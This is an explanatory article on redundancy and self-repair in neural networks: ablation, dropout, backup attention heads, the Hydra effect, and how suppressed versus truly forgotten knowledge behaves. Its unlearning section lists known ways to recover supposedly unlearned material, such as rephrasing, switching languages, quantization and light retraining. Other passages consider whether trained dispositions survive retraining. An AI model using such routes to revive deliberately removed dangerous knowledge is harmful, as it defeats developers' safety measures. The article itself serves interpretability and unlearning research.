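# Redundancy and self-repair in neural networks: how learned behaviors survive noise, pruning and resets

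## What it means for a learned behavior to survive damage

Redundancy and self-repair are two reasons a trained neural network can lose some of its parts and still behave much as it did before. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, and nobody assigns a job to any one of them. When engineers delete some weights to make a trained network smaller, or store them less precisely to make it cheaper to run, the network usually keeps most of its behavior.

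The same tolerance can also cause problems. A researcher who removes a component to learn what it does may see no change and wrongly conclude that it does nothing. A developer who trains a model to forget something dangerous may only have hidden it. Training can also give a model a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as refusing harmful requests or pursuing a goal. Whether it is desirable for a disposition to survive further training or rounding of the weights depends on the disposition.

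Whether a behavior counts as having survived damage also depends on what one tests. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and then removed its units one at a time. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so a test using only fives would have shown an improvement.

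### A transformer in outline

Most of the evidence on language models concerns transformers, the design used by nearly all current ones. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network), which processes the vector at each position separately.

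Both kinds of component add their output to a running total instead of overwriting it, and later components read from that total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Information written there persists unless a later component cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

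Because everything enters by addition, the score of any token is itself a sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

logit = (part from the starting vector) + (sum of the parts from all heads) + (sum of the parts from all MLPs)

However, transformers rescale the total before converting it, and the scaling factor depends on all the components together. The parts are therefore strictly separate only while that factor stays fixed.

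Addition means that a transformer does not fail the way a chain does. Take the toy case that Ferrando and colleagues use, with two layers of one simplified head each. The signal has four routes to the output: straight through, through the first head only, through the second only, or through both. Delete the first head and two routes remain, undisturbed. With more layers the number of routes doubles each time, and deleting one component still leaves half of them. (Half the routes need not mean half the performance, since they carry very unequal loads.)

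The sum also gives two ways to measure how much a component matters. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes both from causal inference. The direct effect is what a component itself adds to the score of an output token, with all other components held fixed. The total effect is how much the output changes when the component is removed and everything after it can respond. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 on the score of "baseball" after a prompt about the sport that Honus Wagner played. If later components react to its removal by adding 1.4 more, the score falls by only 0.6, so the head's total effect is less than a third of its direct effect. One might naively expect the total effect to be larger, since removing an early component should also disrupt later ones.

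### Ways of disturbing a network

A perturbation is any disturbance of a trained network. The experiments use seven main kinds, which differ in what they change and in whether the network can learn afterwards.

| Perturbation | What changes | Does learning follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | One component's output during a run; the weights stay as they were | No |
| Activation noise | Intermediate values during a run, by random amounts | No |
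| Weight noise | The weights themselves, by random amounts | No |
| Pruning | Selected weights or whole components, set to zero for good | Sometimes, to win back lost accuracy |
| Quantization | Most or all weights, each rounded to one of a few values | Usually not |
| Partial reset | Some weights, returned to random, initial or earlier values | Often, to see what comes back |
| Further training | Potentially every weight, in whatever direction lowers the training loss | The learning is the perturbation |

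An experimenter who ablates a component has to put something in place of its output. Zero is the simplest choice. The alternatives are the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on some other input, which is called resample ablation. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied a great deal from one replacement to another. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats all these variants as points on one scale, where the size of the dose each prompt receives depends on the data. On that view, two experiments that both "ablated the head" may have done quite different amounts of damage.

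The perturbations also differ in how they select what to change. Noise and rounding alter weights regardless of what the weights do, and each change is small. Ablation completely disables one chosen component. Pruning also removes parts of the network entirely, but the removals are often scattered across the whole network and usually fall on the weights that seem to contribute least. Further training adjusts each weight in the direction calculated to lower the loss. If the loss penalizes a behavior, training therefore tends to change the weights that produce it, wherever they are in the network.

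### Four reasons why a network keeps working

People use "robustness" to mean at least four things. These can look the same from the outside, because in each case someone damages the network and later finds it working.

The simplest form is passive tolerance, in which the damaged part did little to begin with, so nothing has to compensate for its loss. The digit network of Meyes and colleagues had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and classified 94.6% of test images correctly. Removing the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Removing another lowered it by only 1.4 points, and three more units in the same layer were about as dispensable. The incoming weights of these four had barely changed from their random starting values, so training had apparently never made much use of them.

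A behavior can also survive damage because the network has a spare copy of what was lost, in which case the behavior fails only when both copies are removed. Meyes and colleagues looked for spare copies by removing units in pairs. Removing one pair made the network misclassify more than half of the images of the digit 6, though it had classified those images correctly after losing either unit alone. They interpreted this as redundancy, which is reasonable, but removing two units together can do more harm than the sum of removing each one even without spare copies, because accuracy depends only on which digit scores highest. If the right digit leads by 3 and two units each contribute 2 of that lead, losing either leaves it ahead by 1 and losing both puts it behind by 1, even if the two units respond to entirely different features of the image.

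In self-repair, later components change their output within the same run, without any learning, and the change offsets the ablation. Self-repair therefore shows up as a difference between the intact run and the damaged one, whereas a spare copy does the same thing in both. In a language model with 7 billion weights, McGrath and colleagues found that downstream changes restored about 70% of the score lost to ablations at the middle layers. Some of this repair may be less active than the name implies. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes compensation to a standing property of the intact network, which an ablation merely releases.

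Regrowth needs training. Meyes and colleagues also worked on VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier with 1,000 categories, and removed a quarter of the filters (its basic pattern detectors) in one of its two most important layers. They froze the layers preceding the damaged one and trained the rest. After one pass through the training data, accuracy was within a percentage point of the original, counting an answer as right if the correct category was among the network's top five. They then alternated removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within 4 points of the original. But the retraining used the original set of 1.2 million images, which is enough to learn a function afresh, so the experiment does not show how much of the recovery relied on remnants of the old one.

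Passive tolerance and redundancy are especially easy to confuse, because an unused spare looks just like a part that does nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives a clear example in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Earlier work had documented three heads that do most of a particular task and eight backups for them, which matter little in the intact network but much more once another component is removed. Ranking the heads by the harm from removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94%. So a finding that a component is unimportant holds only for the state in which the network was tested.

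### What a spare copy is worth

Suppose that a network holds three copies of a function, any one of which is enough, and that some kind of damage knocks out each copy with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the function disappears only when all three copies fail:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now add a 2% chance of an event that disables all three at once. The probability of losing the function becomes

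0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

which is about twenty-one times higher. More copies would hardly help, since even ten of them cannot bring the figure below 0.02. Under the same conditions a single copy fails with probability 0.118, so the two spares do still buy something, but they cut the risk by a factor of between five and six. With independent failures they cut it by a hundred.

Redundancy therefore protects a behavior only to the extent that its copies fail independently, and copies in a neural network can fail together. Three attention heads may all read a signal that one earlier head writes. A training run that penalizes a behavior may weaken every copy that contributes to it. Rounding also affects every copy, but the errors in different weights are probably closer to independent, so an estimate that assumes independent failures may be more accurate there. Predicting whether a behavior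 will survive requires knowing the type of damage as well as the number of copies.

Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, uses that word for biological components that can substitute for one another under some conditions and do different things under others. Cells, for example, can process glucose by two distinct pathways, and either can replace the other although their overall effects differ. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, compares a boat with two engines to a boat with sails and oars. Both boats have redundancy, since more than one part can do the job, but contaminated fuel stops both engines, while a dead calm leaves the oars usable. Whitacre reports that in simulations of evolving proteins, systems with partly overlapping functions withstood mutation better than local compensation alone would predict. Neural networks may or may not work this way, but the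 analogy suggests looking for backups among components that normally do something else, as well as among near-duplicates.

### Losing a behavior and suppressing it

Sometimes the damage is intended. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge or a capability from a model, perhaps because the law requires someone's data to be deleted or the knowledge could help someone build a weapon. One basic method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training objective so that the model becomes less likely to produce the text it is supposed to forget.

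If the model then stops producing the text, the behavior may be lost, meaning the machinery behind it is gone, or suppressed, meaning the machinery is still in the weights. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove or suppress, and reports growing evidence that many methods designed for removal in fact work like suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level between suppression and true forgetting, at which the internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but still present. It places most gradient-based methods at the level of suppression.

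Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for a much stricter standard. Under it, the altered model must be approximately indistinguishable from a new model trained from scratch on the full training data minus the part to be forgotten. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between the distributions of models that the two procedures produce, with an explicit measure of distance and a tolerance.

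This standard can help distinguish suppression from forgetting where simpler tests cannot. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question on a topic scores zero for recall, which looks like perfect forgetting. But a model that had never seen the data would probably get some answers partly right from general knowledge, so a score of zero can be a sign of suppression. Yoon and colleagues concede that developers of large models can rarely meet the exact form of the standard. Most papers still use the word in the broader sense.

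Recovery is the more practical evidence. Yoon and colleagues list several ways experimenters have recovered supposedly forgotten material: rephrasing the question, asking in another language, training the network a little more, manipulating its activations, and quantizing it. Extra training is weaker evidence because it might teach the material again. Quantization, which rounds the weights, adds no information about the forgotten subject, so any knowledge that reappears afterward must have been there all along. A failed attempt at recovery proves less, because a better attempt might succeed.

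A model with a suppressed behavior contains both the old capability and a suppression learned in later training, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equally robust. If a perturbation damages the suppression more than the capability, the behavior returns without retraining.

### Which protection, against which damage

The question is which of the four mechanisms (spare copies, self-repair, passive tolerance and regrowth) protects a goal or disposition, and against which perturbation. Regrowth requires further training, so it cannot help against noise or rounding if none follows. When training does follow, a function will probably grow back mainly if the new data reinforce it, and data that reinforce good answers may not reinforce the goal an earlier version of the model had. Spare copies are also hard to preserve through further training, for the reason given above, though training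 might change a backup little if it contributes nothing while the main component is intact.

Whether a disposition survives damage is an empirical question, and these measurements only partly address it. Meyes and colleagues scored image classification, and McGrath and colleagues scored one token in a factual statement. A disposition appears across many situations and need not depend on any identifiable component. It could have more redundancy than a single fact, because many parts of the network contribute to it, or less, because those parts all depend on something they share. Redundancy may also widen the region of weight space in which a disposition persists, which would affect how well it survives any change to the weights.

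## How dropout makes a network store information more than once

Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at every step, so training favors weights that work even with parts missing. It was invented to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, explain that it helps by reducing co-adaptation, in which units come to depend on particular other units. Because those other units may be switched off at any step, a unit lowers the loss only by being useful in many different combinations. The network also becomes tolerant of damage as a by-product, which makes dropout an obvious possible cause when a trained network turns out to hold information in several places.

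For one layer, a training step with dropout runs as follows:

1. Compute the activations (output values) of the layer's units for a training example.
2. Set each activation to zero with probability p, independently of the others, and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p).
3. Pass the result to the next layer, compute the loss and adjust the weights as usual.
4. Draw a new random selection for the next example.

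The multiplication keeps the average input to the next layer the same. With p = 0.5, half the units are missing on average and the outputs of the rest are doubled. After training, all units stay on and nothing needs rescaling. A layer of 20 units already has more than a million possible selections, so training never uses most of the selections in a large layer. But all selections share the same weights, so an adjustment made under one affects the others.

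### Why spreading a signal lowers the loss

A small linear model shows where the pressure toward redundancy comes from. Suppose that the model predicts a number y by multiplying each activation x_j by a weight w_j and adding up the results, and that its loss is the squared error. Dropout multiplies each activation by a random factor, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. This factor has an average of 1 and a variance of

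(1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² − 1 = p/(1 − p)

Dropout therefore leaves the average prediction unchanged but makes individual predictions fluctuate. The average squared error equals the error of the full model plus the variance of these fluctuations. Since units drop out independently, their variances add up:

average loss = (y − Σ w_j x_j)² + p/(1 − p) × Σ w_j² x_j²

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived a penalty of this kind for a broad family of models and showed that it is exact for linear regression. There, it is a form of ridge regression, an older method that penalizes squared weights. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, notes that ridge regression gives identical variables identical weights, while ordinary regression has no unique solution in that case.

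With p = 0.1 and a target of 1, the penalty is 0.111 if a single unit with activation 1 and weight 1 carries the whole signal. If four identical units carry it with weight 1/4 each, the full model makes the same prediction, but the penalty falls to 0.111 × 4 × 1/16 = 0.028. In general, k identical units cut the penalty by a factor of k. Most of the gain comes from the first few units, since going from one unit to two saves 0.056, while going from four to eight saves only 0.014.

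Each of these four units supplies a quarter of the output, so removing one after training lowers the output by a quarter. The remaining three quarters may be enough to preserve the behavior if the network only has to rank the right answer first. But no unit can do the job alone, so the four are not spare copies in the strict sense. The linear argument therefore explains how units share a job much better than it explains backup components.

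Developers commonly penalize squared weights, a practice known as weight decay, but one cannot assume that this replaces dropout's pressure toward redundancy. The two differ once a network has a hidden layer. A signal can pass through one hidden unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, or through four hidden units whose incoming and outgoing weights are all 1/2. Both arrangements transmit the full signal, and the squared weights sum to 2 in both, so weight decay favors neither. Dropout on the hidden units again favors the four, with a penalty of 0.028 compared with 0.111 for the single unit.

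The calculation is less reliable for classifiers, which predict probabilities. Wager and colleagues found that the penalty then also depends on the model's confidence, so a large weight adds little to the penalty if its unit is active only when the prediction is confident. They simulated a task with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples where a useful feature was active, dropout reached 73% accuracy and an ordinary penalty on squared weights reached 66%. Dropout evidently allowed large weights on rare, decisive features. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that in its classification setting the dropout penalty stays bounded even when a single weight grows to infinity, whereas under the squared-loss formula it would grow without limit. Dropout may therefore put little pressure on a network to divide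 a signal among several units for functions that the network uses rarely but performs with confidence.

### More redundancy, fewer features

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) measured redundancy directly in networks small enough to allow it, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. They trained each network on one of two logical functions of two binary inputs. COPY returns the first input and ignores the second. XOR returns 1 if the inputs differ, so neither input alone gives any information about the output. The dropout probabilities were 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

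The measure separates the information that two neurons carry about the next layer into several parts. Information is redundant if either neuron alone provides it, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Redundancy in the hidden layers, averaged over pairs of neurons, rose significantly with dropout on both tasks.

Proca and colleagues then removed neurons from the trained networks one at a time, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. COPY networks trained with dropout lost more than half their neurons before performance suffered. Dropout also made XOR networks more tolerant of losing their least synergistic neurons, but their performance still fell quickly when the most synergistic ones were removed. Dropout had protected the information much more than the step that combines it. If this holds in larger networks, a disposition that depends on weighing several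 facts together may gain less from dropout than a single fact does.

Storing information redundantly takes up room. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a network as a noisy communication channel in which dropout erases a fraction D of the neurons at each layer. If a layer without dropout can carry an amount of information C, a code with no redundancy retains about

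C × (1 − D)^N

after N layers, because every layer loses a further share. A code with enough redundancy to correct the erasures retains about C × (1 − D), however many layers follow. With D = 0.1 and ten layers, that is 35% of the original capacity against 90%. The redundant code distributes each feature over several neurons, so a given neuron takes part in representing several unrelated features. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make networks harder to interpret.

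To test this, Marshall and Kirchner trained an image-reconstruction network with different dropout rates and examined how its activations varied. In a redundant code, a few directions account for most of the variation in activity, and the variance falls off steeply after them. Higher dropout generally produced a steeper fall. This alone doesn't establish redundancy, because a network that simply represented less would show the same pattern. However, random projections of the activations also accounted for more of the variation in the input when dropout was higher, which is hard to explain if the network had only lost information.

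Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, looked at the same trade from the other side, by counting features. They study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. To estimate the number of features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation pattern as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They then compute each entry's share p_i of the total activity and from these shares the number of effective features:

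F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, F drops to about 1.2.

The test networks had 16 to 128 hidden units and learned three tasks, each of which required telling whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to half, and the narrowest networks lost the most. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature came to occupy more neurons and crowded out less important features. As a rough illustration, 64 neurons can hold 64 separate features if each takes up one neuron, but only 32 if each takes up two.

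Accuracy fell too, so the network may never have learned some of the missing features, and Bereska and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary. But theory also suggests that crowding out should happen. According to *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024), earlier work showed that dropout in networks with one hidden layer amounts to a penalty on the nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be smaller when a matrix uses fewer independent directions. The work of Proca and colleagues is also consistent with crowding out, since their COPY networks trained with dropout retained less information about the input they did not need. Dropout can thus make a network more redundant in a way that protects some content at the expense of other content.

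### A large network in which dropout changed almost nothing

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) found no such effect in ResNet50, an image classifier whose second-to-last layer has 2,048 neurons. The researchers trained a new linear classifier on a random subset of these neurons and compared it with one trained on the whole layer. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a random 10% of the neurons was enough to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy. On a set of flower photographs in 102 categories, reaching the same share took about 80% of the neurons. How redundant a layer appears therefore depends heavily on the task.

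Nanda and colleagues then trained versions of ResNet50 with dropout in this layer at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8. They expected redundancy to increase, but the dropout strength had almost no effect. The layer's width mattered much more. When the layer had only eight neurons, the classifiers needed over 90% of them to come close to full performance. They conclude that this kind of redundancy may be inevitable in any sufficiently wide layer.

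These results can all be true, because the experiments differ in three ways that should each affect the outcome. One is layer size. A layer of ten or sixteen neurons has little spare capacity, so extra copies have to displace something else, and the change is easy to measure. With 2,048 neurons, the information is already spread widely without dropout, so dropout can add little.

The position of the dropout matters as well. Nanda and colleagues applied it only to the layer that feeds the final classification, whereas Marshall and Kirchner consider a loss that compounds from layer to layer. For a single layer, N = 1 and their two formulas coincide, so a redundant code has no advantage in capacity. (The linear penalty still favors shared loads in that case, but it says nothing about how much sharing a wide layer would have had anyway.)

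The measures also differ. A newly trained classifier shows whether a subset of neurons still contains the information, but the original network must use its existing weights. Dropout could train those weights to work despite missing inputs without much changing how the information is distributed. The network would then withstand damage better, but the test used by Nanda and colleagues would not detect the improvement. None of these experiments varied width, position and measure together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

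The choice of which neurons to drop during training also affects how well dropout protects a network. In *Excitation Dropout*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer and dropped the largest contributors most often. In a layer of ten neurons with a base rate of one half, a neuron with an average share drops out half the time, a neuron responsible for the whole answer always drops out, and one that contributes nothing always stays. Across four image and video datasets, networks trained this way withstood the later removal of neurons better than networks trained with ordinary dropout, whether the removed neurons were the most relevant, the least relevant or chosen at random. On average, they also had about 77% fewer filters that barely changed during training. The method thus seems to use the sort of parts that Meyes and colleagues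 found idle in their digit network.

All these methods simulate the loss of whole units during training. Rounding the weights or adding noise to them is a different kind of damage. Dropout may also help there by leading training to flatter regions of weight space, but that is a separate question.

### Whether the extra copies resist editing

A model editor is a method for changing one fact in a trained model while leaving the rest alone. If dropout creates several copies of a fact, an edit might change some and miss others. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested this in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, using versions of BERT (a model that fills in missing words) that they had trained from scratch with and without dropout.

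Liu and colleagues represented each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and shuffled the objects so that the model had to learn a new, usually false, answer. The dataset has many differently worded sentences for each relation. They used 95% of the wordings to learn the edits with a method called MEND, which takes the weight change that ordinary training would make and converts it into one meant to alter the chosen fact and little else. They tested the result on the remaining 5%.

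After enough pretraining, edits succeeded more often in the models trained without dropout. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001 over five runs), but Liu and colleagues call these models only "slightly more editable". They found no significant difference with ReFT, which changes the model's internal vectors as it runs and leaves the weights alone.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout led the models to store multiple independent copies of facts. If different wordings draw on different copies, that would explain why an edit learned from some wordings failed to carry over to others. It might also explain the ReFT result, since changing a vector that several copies feed into does not require finding each copy. But Liu and colleagues did not locate or count any copies. The models trained with dropout were also worse language models, which could have made them harder to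 edit for unrelated reasons. The result is modest evidence that redundancy makes targeted changes to the weights harder, which would also make it harder for a developer to get a model to unlearn something.

### Dropout in current language models

The same experiments give developers a reason to train without dropout. Besides BERT, Liu and colleagues trained models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights from the Pythia family, which predict the next token, as current chatbots do. The versions without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on a test of grammar. Among the BERT models, the version without dropout was also better at answering questions and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training, as earlier work had recommended, still gave worse results than not using it.

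Dropout helps most when a network sees the same examples many times and might memorize them. Large language models typically go through their pretraining text about once, so there is little overfitting to prevent. The usual dropout rate has fallen accordingly, from 0.5 when the method appeared in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Liu and colleagues write that large language models no longer use dropout, and cite LLaMA, Meta's family of openly released models, as an example. LLaMA's developers don't report using dropout, but that is weaker evidence than a reported rate of zero, and developers rarely publish the training settings of leading commercial models. Current frontier models probably pretrain without dropout, but this has not been established.

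Fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, often repeats its examples, so the original reason for dropout still applies there. Liu and colleagues used dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.15 when they fine-tuned their BERT models, including those they had pretrained without it. A disposition learned in fine-tuning could therefore develop under dropout even if the knowledge learned in pretraining did not.

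Much of the evidence on backup heads comes from GPT-2 small, which was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. Dropout may have contributed to those backups, so they might be rarer in newer models. But dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a language model trained without it.

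## How later components make up for an ablated one

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*) found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by accident while studying how the model completes one kind of sentence. They had identified three heads that seemed to produce the answer, and they removed all three at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The model still performed almost as well as before.

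### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

The task was indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues measured the model's logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

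Wang and colleagues traced most of this performance to 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use that signal to reduce attention to that name. Three name-mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of whatever name they attend to.

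Wang and colleagues ablated each name mover by replacing its output with its average over sentences of the same pattern that contained three unrelated names. This preserves information about the grammar but not about which name to choose. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then measured again which heads were writing directly to the output, and found that others had taken over. They labeled eight of these backup name movers, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four behaved much like the original name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. One favored "John", and one attended to the second mention of "John" and wrote against that name. Part of the recovery also came from the negative name movers, which pushed less hard against the right name once the name movers were gone. One of them even began to favor it.

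*Conditional Co-Ablation* later tested whether the backups are responsible for the repair. On its prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Unlike the accuracy scores in the digit network of Meyes and colleagues, a logit difference has no threshold that could produce such an excess by itself. If the heads made fixed contributions, their separate effects would add up, apart from the effects of rescaling, so an excess this large suggests that some heads compensated for others.

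In a second, more direct test, the researchers removed the name movers and fixed the outputs of the heads their method had identified as backups to their values in the intact model. The logit difference then dropped sharply, so the change in those heads had been sustaining it. The response was also specific to the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When one of these sets was removed, ranking heads by how much importance they gained identified the known backups slightly less well than chance.

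"Backup" describes what these heads do on this task, and they may have other functions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that on more general text the backup heads sometimes move names with nothing ablated. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names too. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same cue. Ablating the name movers leaves that cue and the earlier word "Mary" in place, so a later head still has the information it needs to move the name.

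### Putting a number on the repair

Wang and colleagues compared performance before and after the ablation. That shows how much was lost in the end, but not how much would have been lost if the rest of the network had stayed as it was. Measuring self-repair requires both the total effect, in which later components respond, and the direct effect, in which they do not. Researchers calculate a head's direct effect from how far its output points in the direction that raises the token's score, with the final scaling factor held fixed. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

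self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. They replace its output with its output on unrelated text, which usually has a direct effect near zero, so the change in direct effect is about −0.5. But the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is then

−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

and later components have made up three fifths of the loss. If the logit had instead risen by 0.1, the self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head contributed in the first place. If it had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda do not count a negative result of this kind as self-repair. They call it downstream breakage, because later components are doing worse without the input they expected.

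The formula gives only the net effect of repair and breakage. Suppose that ablating the head causes a further loss of 0.2 because a later component depended on it, while other components add 0.5. The measured self-repair is still 0.3, although the other components made up 0.5. The formula also misses repair when the ablated head works only by passing information to other heads. Such a head has almost no direct effect to restore, even if another head has taken over its job.

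### Ablating whole layers in Chinchilla

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in a larger model and on a different task. They used a version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, with 7 billion weights. It had been trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of producing the backup heads in their model. Each of the 1,209 prompts broke off just before a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For every prompt, McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer's attention in turn, treating all its heads as one unit and replacing their output with outputs from other prompts. They did the same for each layer's MLP. They tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

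In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. To find out why, the researchers compared every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation and found two kinds of change in later layers.

The first kind of compensation is replacement, in which a later component contributes more after an earlier one is ablated. In examples published by McGrath and colleagues, ablating the attention in an earlier layer, such as layer 18, made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

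The second change occurs in late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's score, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an ablation removes some of the support for that token, these MLPs lower its score less. The score therefore falls less than expected, although no other component has taken over the lost function.

Both changes can produce the same self-repair score. Suppose that an early layer adds 2.0 to a token's logit, and that some later component changes its own contribution by 1.4 when the early layer is gone. The numbers are invented, but they show the difference:

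| | Early layer adds | Later component adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, intact | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Replacement, early layer ablated | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Erasure, intact | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Erasure, early layer ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the ablation causes a loss of 0.6 and the self-repair is 1.4. With replacement, most of the support for the token remains after the ablation, whereas with erasure none does. The loss under erasure looks small only because the late MLP was already canceling most of the early layer's contribution. A high self-repair score is therefore weak evidence that a function has a backup.

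The two changes together produced the recovery of about 70% at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. For each layer, McGrath and colleagues also fitted a straight line relating the direct effect of the ablated attention to the compensation that followed. At layer 23 of 32, the line explained 92% of the variance between prompts, so the compensation there was highly predictable. The slope was less than one at every layer past the thirteenth, which means that later components made up for only part of each unit of direct effect lost.

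Attention accounted for much of the response to ablations in early layers, and MLPs accounted for more of it in later layers. Compensation was most regular at layer 23, where almost all of the response came from the MLPs erasing less and hardly any came from components replacing what was lost.

McGrath and colleagues could not tell how fully the later layer compensates for the ablated one. It may supply only the missing support for one token, or it may also rebuild the features that the ablated layer would have passed on to other components. It would be a full substitute only if it did both. They suggest that experiments with several ablations at once could distinguish these possibilities.

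### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed large parts of the network at a time. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs after removing a single head, using ordinary text. They ablated heads one at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, with up to 7 billion weights. For Pythia and the two GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, the large, mixed text collection Pythia was trained on. A typical head has a sizable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they often restricted the analysis to the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most.

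Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. Some were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no head or MLP comes afterward to compensate. The final rescaling of the residual stream can offset part of a loss by itself. The repair was again incomplete, since removing one of these heads still lowered the score of the correct token a little on average.

Self-repair was also very uneven. Rushing and Nanda write that their data don't fit a simple rule, such as 70% of a late head's direct effect being recovered. The amount of repair varied widely between heads in the same layer. The model could recover most of a head's contribution on one token and almost none on another, and sometimes the repair exceeded the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For at least one head with substantial direct effects, the size of its contribution had no clear relation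 to how much performance fell when it was removed.

Average repair can hide how much repair varies between tokens. Suppose that a head always contributes 0.5, and that when it is ablated, later components add 0.6 on half the tokens and nothing on the rest. The model does slightly better without the head on half the tokens and gets no help on the other half, but the average repair is 0.3, the same as if later components made up three fifths of the loss every time. Expressing repair as a percentage of the direct effect is also misleading when that effect is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number gives a huge result. Rushing and Nanda had to cap their percentages at 0 and 100 for one of their estimates, and they treat the result as a rough indication.

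Later components may not make up for the loss of some heads at all. Rushing and Nanda mention two kinds, previous-token heads (which pass on information about the preceding token) and induction heads (which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text). Their observation is informal, but it fits the evidence from IOI. A backup name mover can replace an ablated one because earlier heads have already identified which name to avoid. If an ablation destroys that signal, neither the name movers nor their backups receive it.

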